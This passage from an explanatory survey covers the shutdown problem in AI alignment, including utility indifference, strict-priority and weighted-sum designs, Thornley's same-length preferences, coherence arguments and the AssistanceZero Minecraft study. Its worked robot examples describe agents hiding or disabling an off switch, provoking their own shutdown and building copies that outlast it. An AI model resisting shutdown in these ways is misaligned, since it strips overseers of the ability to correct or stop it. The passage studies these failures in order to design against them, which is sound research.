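Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the method scales to complex environments. The designer still has to choose λ, and a poor choice can make the agent reckless or useless. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* instead adjusts λ while the agent is running, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for controlling error rates. This gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The paper also replaces the Q-values with scoring functions the designer can choose.

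An impact penalty can make a question more or less valuable. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the things are clutter, it can only clear the shelf or leave it alone, and asking carries no impact penalty. With λ at 0, a truthful answer is worth 5, as before. With λ at 10, the penalty for clearing the shelf is 4, and the answer is worth 5.4. With λ at 24, the penalty is 9.6, so clearing the shelf is worth only 0.4 even if the things are clutter. The answer is then worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so if asking reduces utility by 1, the robot leaves the shelf alone without asking.

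## Rules added to make an agent accept shutdown

A robot with an impact penalty will still hide its off switch if it expects the gain from staying on to exceed the penalty. Some researchers therefore try to build the shutdown response directly into the agent. Soares and colleagues listed requirements for such a design. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and should neither prevent nor cause the press. It should build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Within these limits, it should pursue its ordinary goal as well as it can.

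### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues modelled the problem in three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The simplest design gives the agent a utility function with two parts:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S if somebody does

U_N describes the ordinary goal. U_S assigns a value c to shutting down and a lower value to anything else, so the agent shuts down once somebody has pressed the button. Its behaviour before then depends on c.

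Suppose clearing a shelf is worth 10 to the robot, and the owner has a 50% chance of pressing the button first. The robot can hide the button to stop her from pressing it, or misbehave so that she probably presses it. Either action takes effort, which reduces the value of clearing the shelf to 9.

| | Chance that she presses | Expected utility if c = 0 | If c = 10 | If c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
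| Leave the button alone | 50% | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Hide the button | 0% | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Misbehave | 90% | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

The robot hides the button if c is below 8 and misbehaves if c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent will accept a loss to prevent the press if c is too low, or to cause it if c is too high. They warn that if c is too high, the agent might deliberately cause harm to make its programmers press the button.

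Setting c = 10 works here because 10 is the most the robot can get if she doesn't press. But if the next shelf is worth 20, a robot with c = 10 will hide the button again, so the designer needs a correction that changes with the situation.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already proposed one. He imagined an AI with motives that nobody fully understands, and a guard who can blow it up. Such an AI would normally try to seize the detonator before misbehaving. If it didn't care whether the explosives went off, seizing the detonator would only complicate its plan. Applied to the button, his corrected utility for a course of events h is

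v(h) = u(h) if nobody presses the button

v(h) = u(h) − E[u | press] + E[u | no press] if somebody does

Both expectations cover only courses of events with the same history up to the moment of the press. When v is averaged over the cases where she presses, the first two terms cancel and leave E[u | no press], which is also the average of v over the cases where she doesn't press. The agent expects the same utility either way, so it won't give up anything to change the probability of a press. In the example, leaving the button alone now scores 10, and both hiding it and misbehaving score 9.

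If u is the two-part function, the robot still shuts down when somebody presses the button, because the correction adds the same amount to every action it could take from then on. The design also interferes little with the ordinary task, since the robot works on it as usual until the button is pressed.

### What an indifferent agent neglects

The corrected score of a plan is its expected utility given that nobody presses the button. The robot therefore plans as though nobody will ever press it, which is dangerous if the owner presses it when something goes wrong.

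Suppose the robot can clear the shelf carefully, which is worth 10, or quickly. The quick method is worth 12 in 80% of cases. In the other 20%, things start to break and the owner presses the button, but too late to prevent a loss of 50. The true expected utility of the quick method is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × (−50) = −0.4. The correction raises the average utility in the bad cases to 12, so the robot values the quick method at 12 overall and chooses it over the careful one.

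Armstrong recommended tying the correction to an event such as a quantum measurement. Its probability stays constant, and the AI can't become certain of the result in advance. Such certainty could make the correction divide zero by zero. The measurement is also unrelated to how well the AI's plan is going, whereas a person's decision to press a button usually depends on it.

An indifferent robot also has no reason to look after the button. Carey points out that an AI might find another use for the button's parts. If the robot can use the button's battery to work faster, so that clearing the shelf is worth 11, it will take the battery out. Arbital's *Utility indifference* therefore adds the aim that the AI should want to preserve the switch and its effects even if it can modify itself.

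An indifferent robot will also leave the off switch out of any machine it builds if that saves a little effort. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports that Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they considered fail their requirement about new agents. Armstrong expected a self-improving AI to keep the correction in most cases but warned that this was not automatic. The AI might also raise the utility of misbehaving in situations that the correction doesn't cover.

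*Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, gives conditions under which indifference works. The person must stay well enough informed to ask for shutdown when it would help, and the robot and any agents it has built must remain able to obey. The robot must also treat every instruction as possible, and being cautious must not require any sacrifice. Indifference doesn't bring about the first two conditions, so the designer must secure them another way.

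If the robot is uncertain about its ordinary goal, it can still have reason to ask about its task, because a truthful answer about the shelf is worth as much as before. But it has no reason to tell the owner things that matter only to her decision about the button. It won't make an effort to hide a fault from her or to report one.

Mistakes in the rule can bring back the original problem. If a separate program miscalculates the correction and makes shutdown worth 7 instead of 10, the robot hides the button. Soares and colleagues also note that safe shutdown is hard to define. If the definition requires only that the motors stop, a robot carrying a vase may drop it.

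*Corrigibility Transformation* develops a related idea, in which the agent can refuse a shutdown command without any loss. The designer scores each action by what the agent predicts it would achieve if it refused shutdown, whether or not it actually refuses, and adds a small bonus for accepting. In the shelf example, leaving the button alone and accepting shutdown scores slightly more than 10, while hiding the button scores about 9.

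The paper proves that this method does not reduce performance on the original goal, and reports that it worked in small grid worlds. It also warns designers to make sure that disrupting the shutdown channel always leaves the agent worse off, because a robot that gained from taking the button's battery would still take it.

### Strict priority

*Absolutist AI* (2023) argues that it is nearly impossible to make an agent indifferent to whether people press its shutdown button. It proposes an agent that would prefer people not to press the button but has strict duties to leave the button alone and to shut down when it is pressed. This agent doesn't need to be indifferent, but it has a motive to look for loopholes in its duties. A robot with a duty to stop its own program might start a copy first.

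Benavoli and colleagues work out what such a priority requires mathematically. In their shutdown game, an act specifies whether the robot shuts down and what it does about its task. They want the robot never to block a shutdown the person has ordered and never to cause one she hasn't ordered. They also want her preferences about the task to be independent of her preferences about shutdown.

Given that independence, an act's utility is the value of its shutdown part plus the value of its task part. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot can meet the other two requirements for every task only if the value of shutting down depends on what the person has ordered. The simplest solution is to add a bonus for obeying her that is larger than any possible difference in task value.

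A finite bonus for complying can fail because task values add up. If the bonus is 100 and each shelf is worth 10, the robot complies when it has ten shelves or fewer left to clear. With eleven, evading shutdown is worth 110, so it evades. An infinite bonus would fail too, because every compliant act would score infinity and the robot would have no basis for choosing a good way of clearing shelves over a bad one.

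The proposed solution is a lexicographic ordering. The robot first compares two acts by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction, and considers its task of clearing shelves only if they tie. No number of cleared shelves can outweigh the instruction, but the robot still chooses the best way to clear shelves when it is allowed to run.

Benavoli and colleagues advise designers to build this ordering in, because a robot may not learn it from examples. Suppose people wanted the robot to keep running in 90% of the training examples, and the data don't record what they had told the robot to do. The robot would learn that running is better and would resist shutdown. They leave open how to build the ordering into a real system.

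The proof covers less than the original problem. The person gives her instruction before the robot acts, so the robot cannot influence it. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out time, and that a robot might give something up now to be able to manipulate its button later. They also assume that she makes no mistakes about the shutdown instruction, although she may be wrong about the task. Their earlier results still apply to the task, so an uncertain robot may have a reason to defer to her about it.

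Strict priorities also cause problems when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot with an absolute rule against killing, which may refuse to drive out for coffee because any drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider shutdown a better candidate for a strict priority because the instruction is fairly clear and designers can prepare for its effects, as airlines do by having a pilot ready when the autopilot switches off. But if the top priority were the probability of obeying future shutdown orders, a robot might check its switch forever, because each check could make obedience slightly more likely and no lower-priority task could outweigh that gain.

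### Five goals with spaced weights

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies strict priority to a version of the off-switch game in which each side may know things the other doesn't. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms. The example weights below meet Nayebi's conditions if every irreversible action incurs at least half the maximum impact penalty.

| Term | Score | Weight |
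|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting or switching off without it | 10 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, down to −1 | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Low impact | 0 if the agent's ability to pursue other goals is unchanged, down to −1 | 5 |
| Task | Between −1 and 1 | 1 |

Waiting for approval scores 20 points more on deference than acting without it. Truthfulness, impact and the task together can make a difference of at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points. So if waiting leaves the switch working, the agent can't gain enough by acting alone to make up for the 20 points it loses.

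Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights, an agent following the best policy always waits, preserves the switch, never lies and avoids irreversible actions. This holds whatever the agent and the person know, and however often the person makes mistakes. In the hotel example, Rob would ask Alice even if he were almost sure she would like the hotel and thought she often answered wrongly.

Under these rules, the robot at the shelf constantly interrupts its owner for approval, even when asking loses far more than the answer is worth. The truthfulness term penalises lies but doesn't reward the robot for volunteering information, so a robot that sends no messages gets the full score. It has a reason to volunteer information only if that helps with the task, which has the smallest weight.

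Obedience doesn't guarantee a good result either. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the requirements for a single step and still do harm on average. This could happen if the owner approved everything. To rule it out, Nayebi assumes that the owner refuses whenever she should expect the action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself does no harm on average.

A real system would have to learn the five terms from data. Nayebi shows that the probability of a failure, such as acting without approval, is at most proportional to the errors in learning and planning. With the example weights and perfect planning, the error in the learned total must stay below about 0.0008 to keep this bound below 1%. For scale, deference alone contributes between −10 and 10 to the total. The error must be that small in every possible situation, including those unlike any in training. Because the bound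 describes the worst case, a less accurate system might still behave well, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

The theorem needs stronger conditions for tasks with many steps. To ensure that the agent can never gain from a single lapse through later rewards, the conditions force it to value a reward one step ahead at less than a tenth of the same reward now. Even at one tenth, the robot in the garden would value felling the tree at 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 and waiting for the owner's answer at 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so it would propose felling the tree at once and leave her to notice that waiting was better. The guarantee of benefit over many steps is weaker still, because it holds only if the robot's average task utility in safe rounds equals the highest possible in any round.

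Nayebi also requires every agent that the robot creates to inherit all five terms. If an attacker overwrites these terms, people can check the altered agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps. But no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever break the rules, because it would also solve the halting problem, which is the unsolvable problem of deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop.

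### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley took another approach in 2024 and asked which features of an ordinary agent's preferences make it care about its button. His agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the six assumptions behind the main theorem:

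- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a result it likes better.
- Shifting probability between results it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only what happens as a result.

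Such an agent will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects with a press. According to Benavoli and colleagues, Thornley also shows that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

Utility indifference is meant to avoid both, but the indifference is easily broken. Suppose a robot is indifferent between clearing three shelves before shutdown and clearing ten shelves without being shut down. If the robot prefers clearing more shelves and an eleventh becomes available, it will prefer to avoid shutdown.

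Thornley's proposal uses incomplete preferences. An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. With incomplete preferences, it may have no preference between two options and still have none after one of them improves slightly. Thornley wants an agent to prefer one trajectory (a whole course of events) to another only if both have the same length.

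The robot then compares its options separately for each length of time it might run. Suppose the owner may switch it off after one hour, and otherwise it will run for two. Hiding the button takes as long as clearing one shelf.

| | Shelves cleared in one hour | Shelves cleared in two hours | Chance of two hours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 6 | 12 | 50% | 9 |
| Hide the button | 5 | 11 | 90% | 10.4 |

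A robot that maximises the average number of shelves it clears hides the button, because that gives it a better chance of a second hour. If the robot follows Thornley's rule instead, it doesn't count that better chance as an advantage. It leaves the button alone because hiding it means clearing fewer shelves, whether the robot runs for one hour or two.

In 2026, Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents towards this behaviour. In their grid worlds, an agent collected coins and could press a button that delayed shutdown. The training reward encouraged the agent to vary how long it ran. They measured this variation by its entropy, which is 1 bit if the agent chooses two lengths equally often, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They also measured the coins it collected as a share of the most it could have collected in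 the time it had. According to Thorstad, the agents came close to the best possible score on both measures.

Thorstad objects that the second measure does not count a large loss. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or ten in a long one. An ordinary agent always chooses the long run and collects ten. An agent that chooses each length half the time collects 5.5 on average, yet both agents get a perfect score for usefulness. If the long run offered 100 coins, the averages would be 100 and 50.5. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

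The rule can also interfere with ordinary maintenance. If recharging takes as long as hiding the button and has the same effect on how long the robot runs, the rule that stops the robot from hiding the button also stops it from recharging. A designer could try to count only shutdowns that people order, but the robot would then need a reliable way to recognise those shutdowns.

Sometimes one option is better for a short run and another for a long one, so the robot needs a way to choose between them. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that such an agent will treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Suppose the owner has ordered shutdown in an hour, with a 1% chance that the command will fail. The robot can clear six shelves in that hour and six more if it survives, or spend the hour preparing and clear thirty if it survives. If it gives both lengths equal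 weight, preparing scores 15 and clearing shelves now scores 9, so it prepares. On average, preparing clears only 0.3 shelves, while clearing shelves now clears about 6.

The robot still has a reason to ask about its task if the answer improves the result for a run of a given length, but it has no special reason to tell the owner about a fault that might lead her to switch it off. A mistake in defining length could also defeat the rule. If length means how long the robot's own program runs, building a copy to continue after its shutdown would not change the length, so the robot could prefer to build one.

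### Whether shutdown needs a special rule

Thorstad questions whether researchers have shown that any of this is necessary. In his version of the problem, the agent has to accept shutdown only in specified circumstances, the shutdown request can take any form instead of requiring a button, and the agent may encourage its own shutdown. For arguments about existential risk, the relevant circumstances are those in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

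His main reply to Thornley is that an agent may want to keep running in general but want to stop when someone asks it to, just as a dog may want to eat something it has found in the street and still drop it when told. A request to stop is also evidence that something is wrong. An agent that cares about human preferences may also dislike defying the request itself, apart from any consequences, which contradicts Thornley's sixth assumption.

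The argument from evidence works well if the agent's beliefs are reasonable. Suppose a robot has a plan worth 20 if it goes well and −1,000 if it causes a disaster, and thinks the chance of disaster is 1%. The plan has an expected utility of 9.8. People would ask the robot to stop in 90% of the cases where a disaster was coming and in 5% of the others. If they ask, the robot's estimate of the chance of disaster rises to about 15%, the plan's expected utility falls to about −137, and the robot stops.

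If the robot had started with a one-in-a-million probability of disaster, the same request would raise it only to about one in 56,000. The plan would still be worth almost 20, so the robot would carry on. As in the off-switch game, the robot's prior determines whether it defers, even when the problem is restricted to catastrophes.

Thorstad replies that defenders of the shutdown problem must then argue that advanced agents will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even after an emphatic warning. Thornley's theorem shows what follows if an agent prefers one result to the other, but not how often a request would fail to change that preference, so it doesn't establish this.

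Thorstad makes a similar criticism of a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. If the agent values the future highly enough, each reward function that favours shutdown in a new situation has counterparts that favour staying on. The number of counterparts grows with the number of states the agent can keep returning to, until shutdown becomes unlikely. Thorstad objects to the assumption of equal likelihood because current AI systems apply what they learned in one situation to similar ones. A system trained to honour shutdown requests may therefore honour new ones too.

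These objections weaken the claim that advanced agents will probably resist shutdown, but they don't show that a shutdown request will work when an agent's beliefs are wrong. Whether a special rule is worthwhile then depends on how much it loses in ordinary use. In the ten-coin example, the rule loses 4.5 coins per run. If a disaster is as bad as losing 1,000 coins, a rule that reliably prevents it is worth having only if the robot would otherwise cause one by ignoring a request in more than 0.45% of runs. For a rule that loses only 0.1 coins per run, the threshold is 0.01%. Thorstad's demand for more evidence is therefore a stronger argument against Thornley's rule than against a design that leaves ordinary work almost unchanged.

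## Whether an added rule differs from a utility function

Nayebi's agent follows a ranked set of rules by maximising a single weighted sum. If a designer can write "wait for approval" into a utility function, then an agent that follows this rule is an expected utility maximiser too. The two camps might then disagree only about words.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

The same move works for every rule, sensible or not. Take any robot, and let its history h be everything it has observed and done so far. Define a utility function over histories and actions:

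U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would take action a after history h

U(h, a) = 0 if it would do anything else

The robot scores 1 at every step, and any robot that behaves differently scores less somewhere, so the robot maximises U. (If the task can end early, U must also give 0 for every step after the first departure. Otherwise the robot might score more by departing once to keep the task going.)

This function fits a robot that asks before clearing a shelf just as well as it fits one that empties every shelf into the bin or one that only twitches.

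Rohin Shah used this argument against people who inferred that a capable AI will pursue goals because it will maximise expected utility. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his reasoning. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. The comment accepts the logic but argues that Shah overlooks an important connection between coherent preferences and goals.

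Shah's argument also applies to the weakest claim about caution, that a maximiser can ask, wait or defer. This claim is true but uninformative, because a maximiser can also do the opposite. Someone who learns only that a robot maximises some utility function has no reason to expect it to ask anything.

The derivation in the shelf example was informative because it fixed the utility function first and gave asking no value of its own. The robot asked because the answer could improve its choice. In Nayebi's sum, by contrast, the designer directly assigns points for waiting.

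A designer could block the all-purpose function by allowing only utility functions over snapshots of the world. But a snapshot of a cleared shelf may look the same whether or not the robot asked first, so such a function could miss an owner's preference for being asked. Functions over whole histories can include that preference, but allowing all of them rules out no behaviour.

### Four axioms and two designs that break them

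Expected utility theory has more content if an outcome must keep the same value wherever it appears. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified the preferences that meet this condition. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists its four axioms. (EJT is Elliott Thornley, who proposed the agent with preferences only between trajectories of the same length.)

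- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z if X is likely enough, and keep Y if Z is likely enough.

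An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents the agent as maximising expected utility.

Strict priority for shutdown breaks continuity. Suppose the robot can obey a shutdown order after clearing ten shelves (X), obey it after clearing none (Y), or disobey it (Z). It prefers X to Y and Y to Z. Continuity requires it to accept some gamble between X and Z instead of Y. But every such gamble carries some chance of disobedience, so the robot keeps Y even if that chance is one in a billion.

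No utility function can reproduce this. Let X be worth 10, Y be worth 0 and Z be worth −1,000,000. The robot will then risk disobedience to clear ten shelves if the chance of disobeying is below about one in 100,000. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but never to zero.

In any one finite problem, though, a large enough bonus for obedience leads to the same choices as giving obedience strict priority, as Benavoli and colleagues found with their bonus for obeying a shutdown order. If compliance is uncertain, the bonus has to be much larger than any difference in task value. Suppose task values differ by at most 10, and any two options with different chances of obedience differ by at least 0.001. With a bonus above 10,000, the robot then always chooses the option with the higher chance of obedience. But a bonus of 11,000 is too small if the robot finds an option that gains 10 on the task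 and lowers the chance of obedience by only 0.0001, because that reduction lowers expected utility by just 1.1.

Thornley's design violates completeness because it relies on what he calls preferential gaps. For example, someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be undecided if the egg comes with an extra dollar.

The robot in Thornley's design has no preference between clearing three shelves in one hour and clearing ten in two, or between clearing four in one hour and clearing ten in two. If a utility function assigned equal utility to the options in each pair, clearing three shelves in one hour would have the same utility as clearing four in one hour. But the robot prefers four to three when both take one hour, so no utility function can represent its preferences.

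People's preferences may also be incomplete, which affects whether a machine defers to them. Suppose Alice is comparing two hotels. One scores 8 for comfort and 2 for price, and the other scores 3 and 7. If she has to pick, she chooses the more comfortable hotel whenever she gives comfort more than half the weight. If that weight drifts between 0.4 and 0.6 from day to day, she will sometimes reverse her choice.

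Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare looks error-prone to the machine, even if she is fully rational. A machine that is certain of her preferences will then bypass her. If she can answer that the options are incomparable, a fully rational person no longer looks error-prone, and deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives on all her criteria. They object that developers generally force a choice when they collect preference data to align AI systems.

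### Three tests

The axioms separate strict priority and Thornley's design from expected utility maximisation. They don't separate Nayebi's weighted sum from the robot that asks at the shelf, although only one of them has a built-in reward for waiting. To tell a derived behaviour from an imposed one, it is more useful to check what the behaviour depends on:

- Does it vanish when the person's answer can no longer inform the agent?
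- Does it give way when the agent's confidence or the stakes rise?
- Does it survive an error in the prior?

Rob, the assistant that books hotels for Alice, could be built in two versions. One maximises Alice's expected utility. The other must get her approval before booking, and this rule has strict priority over everything else. Both start with the first hotel, which is worth anything from −40 to 60, and Alice's verdict is wrong 5% of the time. The first version defers because deferring has an expected utility of 16.7, compared with 10 for booking at once, while the second defers because its rule requires it.

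| What changes | Rob as a maximiser | Rob with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A bad phone line turns Alice's replies into random ones | Books without asking | Asks and obeys |
| A good hotel becomes worth 300 on average instead of 30 | Books without asking | Asks and obeys |
| The hotel is worth −8, but Rob starts with a range from −10 to 90 | Books without asking | Asks and obeys |

If Alice's replies are random, deferring is worth only 5, so the maximiser books. It also books when a good hotel is worth 300, because mistaken refusals would lose 9 on average (0.6 × 0.05 × 300), while correct ones would prevent an average loss of only 7.6 (0.4 × 0.95 × 20). Rob is right to book in both cases if his beliefs are accurate, and the rule loses Alice an average of 5 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. With the wrong prior, the maximiser books a hotel that loses her 8. Under the rule, Alice refuses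 it 95% of the time, so her average loss is 0.4.

Higher stakes can strengthen derived deference as well as weaken it. If Alice never errs, asking about the second hotel (which Rob thinks is worth between −10 and 90) gains 0.5, so Rob won't ask if interrupting her loses 1. If the booking is for fifty people and the hotel's possible gains and losses are fifty times as large, asking gains 25, so Rob asks. Higher stakes weaken deference when they make a mistaken refusal worse without making a correct one more useful.

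No single test is enough. Suppose having the final say is worth 6 to Alice in itself. If Rob is a maximiser and knows this, he will defer about the first hotel even if her replies are random, because deferring is then worth 5 + 6 = 11. This deference comes from Alice's preferences, even though it doesn't depend on information from her. Rob stops deferring when he is more confident, as with the second hotel, where deferring to random replies is worth 20 + 6 = 26 and booking is worth 40. He also stops if his prior leaves out her wish to have the final say.

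A Rob with a finite penalty falls between the other two versions. If Rob loses 100 for booking without approval, it still defers in all three rows of the table, but it books despite the penalty once a good hotel is worth more than about 3,600 on average. This Rob is an ordinary maximiser by the axioms, yet below that threshold it gets the same test results as the Rob with the strict rule.

So the objection is partly right. Whether to call the penalty part of Rob's goal is a question about words, but whether Rob will book a hotel when it is confident and wrong depends on whether there is a penalty and how large it is.

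A rule that passes the test about the prior can still fail if the rule itself contains errors. If Rob's software mistakes "I'd rather not" for approval, giving approval strict priority won't stop the booking. The designer no longer has to give Rob accurate beliefs about Alice's tastes, but does have to define approval correctly. Defining approval is probably easier for a hotel booking than for a plan whose consequences Alice can't understand.

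### Whether capable agents must satisfy the axioms

Another objection to designs that break an axiom is that capable agents will end up satisfying all four. If so, strict priority for obedience would give way to a finite exchange rate between obedience and cleared shelves, and enough cleared shelves would outweigh obedience.

Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* presents Yudkowsky's case for expecting this. Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He has a mushroom slice and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. He then swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, both for free, and ends up where he started but a penny poorer. He has followed a dominated strategy, because by his own standards he would have been better off keeping the first slice.

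A similar argument supports independence. In a version of the Allais paradox, most people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 · u($5m). The second requires 0.45 · u($5m) > 0.5 · u($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 · u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first.

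Arbital's example turns this into a loss. A coin toss decides whether the person gets nothing or plays for the prize, and a switch determines whether the prize is the sure million or the 90% chance. Before the toss, he pays a penny to set the switch to the 90% chance. If he gets to play, he pays another penny to set it back to the sure million.

Arbital says that many such results reveal the same mathematical structure. It concedes that its demonstrations are not proofs and that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But it suggests that people might not notice where a much more capable machine still falls short of coherence, so the machine would look coherent to them.

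EJT replies that no theorem shows an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention such strategies, and the complete class theorem, which does, assumes complete and transitive preferences. The remaining arguments are money pumps like the pizza story, which rely on assumptions about how the agent behaves.

The assumption is doubtful for the completeness axiom. Suppose a robot with Thornley's preferences can clear six shelves in one hour. It has no preference between this and clearing twelve in two hours, so it may switch to the longer run. It also has no preference between the longer run and clearing five shelves in one hour, so it may switch again. It would then clear five shelves in an hour when it could have cleared six.

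The robot can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If it has turned down six shelves in one hour, it refuses five in one hour and keeps the longer run. EJT argues that this policy blocks every money pump of this kind. He also shows that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what choices are coming, and it can predict what it will do later. But the policy makes the robot's choices depend on its past, so an arbitrary early choice can affect how long it runs.

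A robot that gives obedience strict priority is also hard to lead into a certain loss. It will give up a cleared shelf to remove a one-in-a-million risk of disobeying, or even a one-in-a-billion risk. A designer may find this wasteful, but each time the robot gets something it ranks above the shelf.

Even where a money pump would work, the threat may be small. Someone has to know about the flaw in the agent's preferences and be able to offer the right trades, and fraudsters usually find it easier to lie. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences among three suppliers even if every director ranks them consistently, and these companies survive. A developer who spends computing power on removing such circles also has less left for making the system better informed.

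These points weaken the argument that capable agents must satisfy the axioms, but not the more modest claim that something pushes them towards doing so. Grace argues, against Shah, that coherence arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. Training is one plausible source of this force. If developers reward a system for its results, a system that wastes effort by returning to where it started will score worse, so training will tend to remove the habit. This conclusion depends on what developers reward, which the axioms don't specify.

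Developers can also reward the way a system gets its results. For example, a trading program could copy a trader that seeks only profit whenever that trader's next move would be legal, and otherwise make no trade. The program would maximise a utility function over actions as well as outcomes, so nobody could money-pump it into breaking the law. But it may be harder to train, because a trade's profit is known within a day, while a court may take years to decide whether the trade was legal. Decision theory doesn't determine whether developers will accept that delay, or whether competition will favour those who don't.

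A machine with unusual preferences would also not necessarily remove them when it builds a successor. Suppose the robot with Thornley's preferences could build one with complete preferences. The successor would clear five shelves an hour instead of six, but would have a better chance of running longer. For a run of any given length, the successor does worse by the builder's standards, so the builder has a reason not to make it.

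## What has been measured in working systems

The robots in the examples so far could list every goal hypothesis and calculate each expected utility exactly. A working system has to estimate expected utilities, often when there are too many possible goals to list. Early experiments, such as the one with lava, used small grid maps. Since 2025, researchers have built assistants that track an uncertain goal in a complex video game and in ordinary conversation.

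### Building a house without seeing the plan

Minecraft is a video game in which players build things out of blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues turned it into an assistance game in which a person and an AI assistant build a house together, but only the person can see the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The players share a score, which rises by 1 when either of them correctly places or breaks a block and falls by 1 when either makes a mistake.

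The assistant, AssistanceZero, is based on AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero has to know how the game is scored, but an assistant that can't see the plan doesn't know which blocks will gain points. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network that makes four predictions:

- which of its own actions look promising;
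- how many points the players are likely to gain from now on;
- how probable each type of block is at each position in the plan;
- what the person is likely to do next.

The program chooses an action by simulating it, sampling how the person is likely to respond, and averaging the score over the plans it considers possible. The simulated response also changes the predicted plan, so the search accounts for what the assistant could learn later. This approximates expected utility maximisation with an uncertain goal.

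Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a common method that learns by trial and error and doesn't search ahead. They paired each assistant with a program that imitates human players and tested it on new houses. Working alone, the program completed 71% of a house on average and placed or broke 200 blocks. The first PPO assistant built none of the house, and the best built 7%. AssistanceZero built 27%, which raised the completed share to 80% and reduced the program's actions from 200 to 158.

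The first PPO assistant learned to build little or nothing because most of its early attempts had lost points. An observer might have mistaken this for caution. The assistant performed better when the researchers rewarded it only for its own blocks, but they warned that this could be dangerous, because it might gain by preventing the person from building.

AssistanceZero was also compared with assistants trained in ways that resemble the first two stages of chatbot training. This comparison used a more realistic simulated person.

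| Assistant | Share of house completed | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict what players do | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Then trained to imitate an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The difference in the share completed is within the margin of error, but AssistanceZero clearly saved the person work. The comparison did not include full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is hard to apply to a game with two players.

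Sixteen people then built houses with and without help. They rated each assistant's helpfulness on a five-point scale. AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, the assistant trained by imitation 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

### Corrections, waiting and the model of the person

AssistanceZero learned from corrections, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so. In one case, it built the walls of a house too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and broke the others. The theory predicts this, because breaking a block is evidence about the person's plan.

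The study is weaker evidence about deference, because the assistant still decided for itself what to do after a correction and could have put the block back. The person had no off switch, and the study did not test whether the assistant would accept a correction it had strong reason to doubt.

The experiment also provides little evidence about waiting. Its main measures were progress on the house, the person's actions and ratings of the assistant, none of which shows how often the assistant held back to learn more. The game gives the assistant little reason to wait. Suppose it is 70% sure that a position should hold wood. Placing wood there scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, and if wood is wrong, breaking the block regains the lost point. A mistake therefore mainly wastes time, so a maximiser will often act first and correct the result later, as with the tree in the pot. The assistant also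 could not ask questions, so it could learn only by watching.

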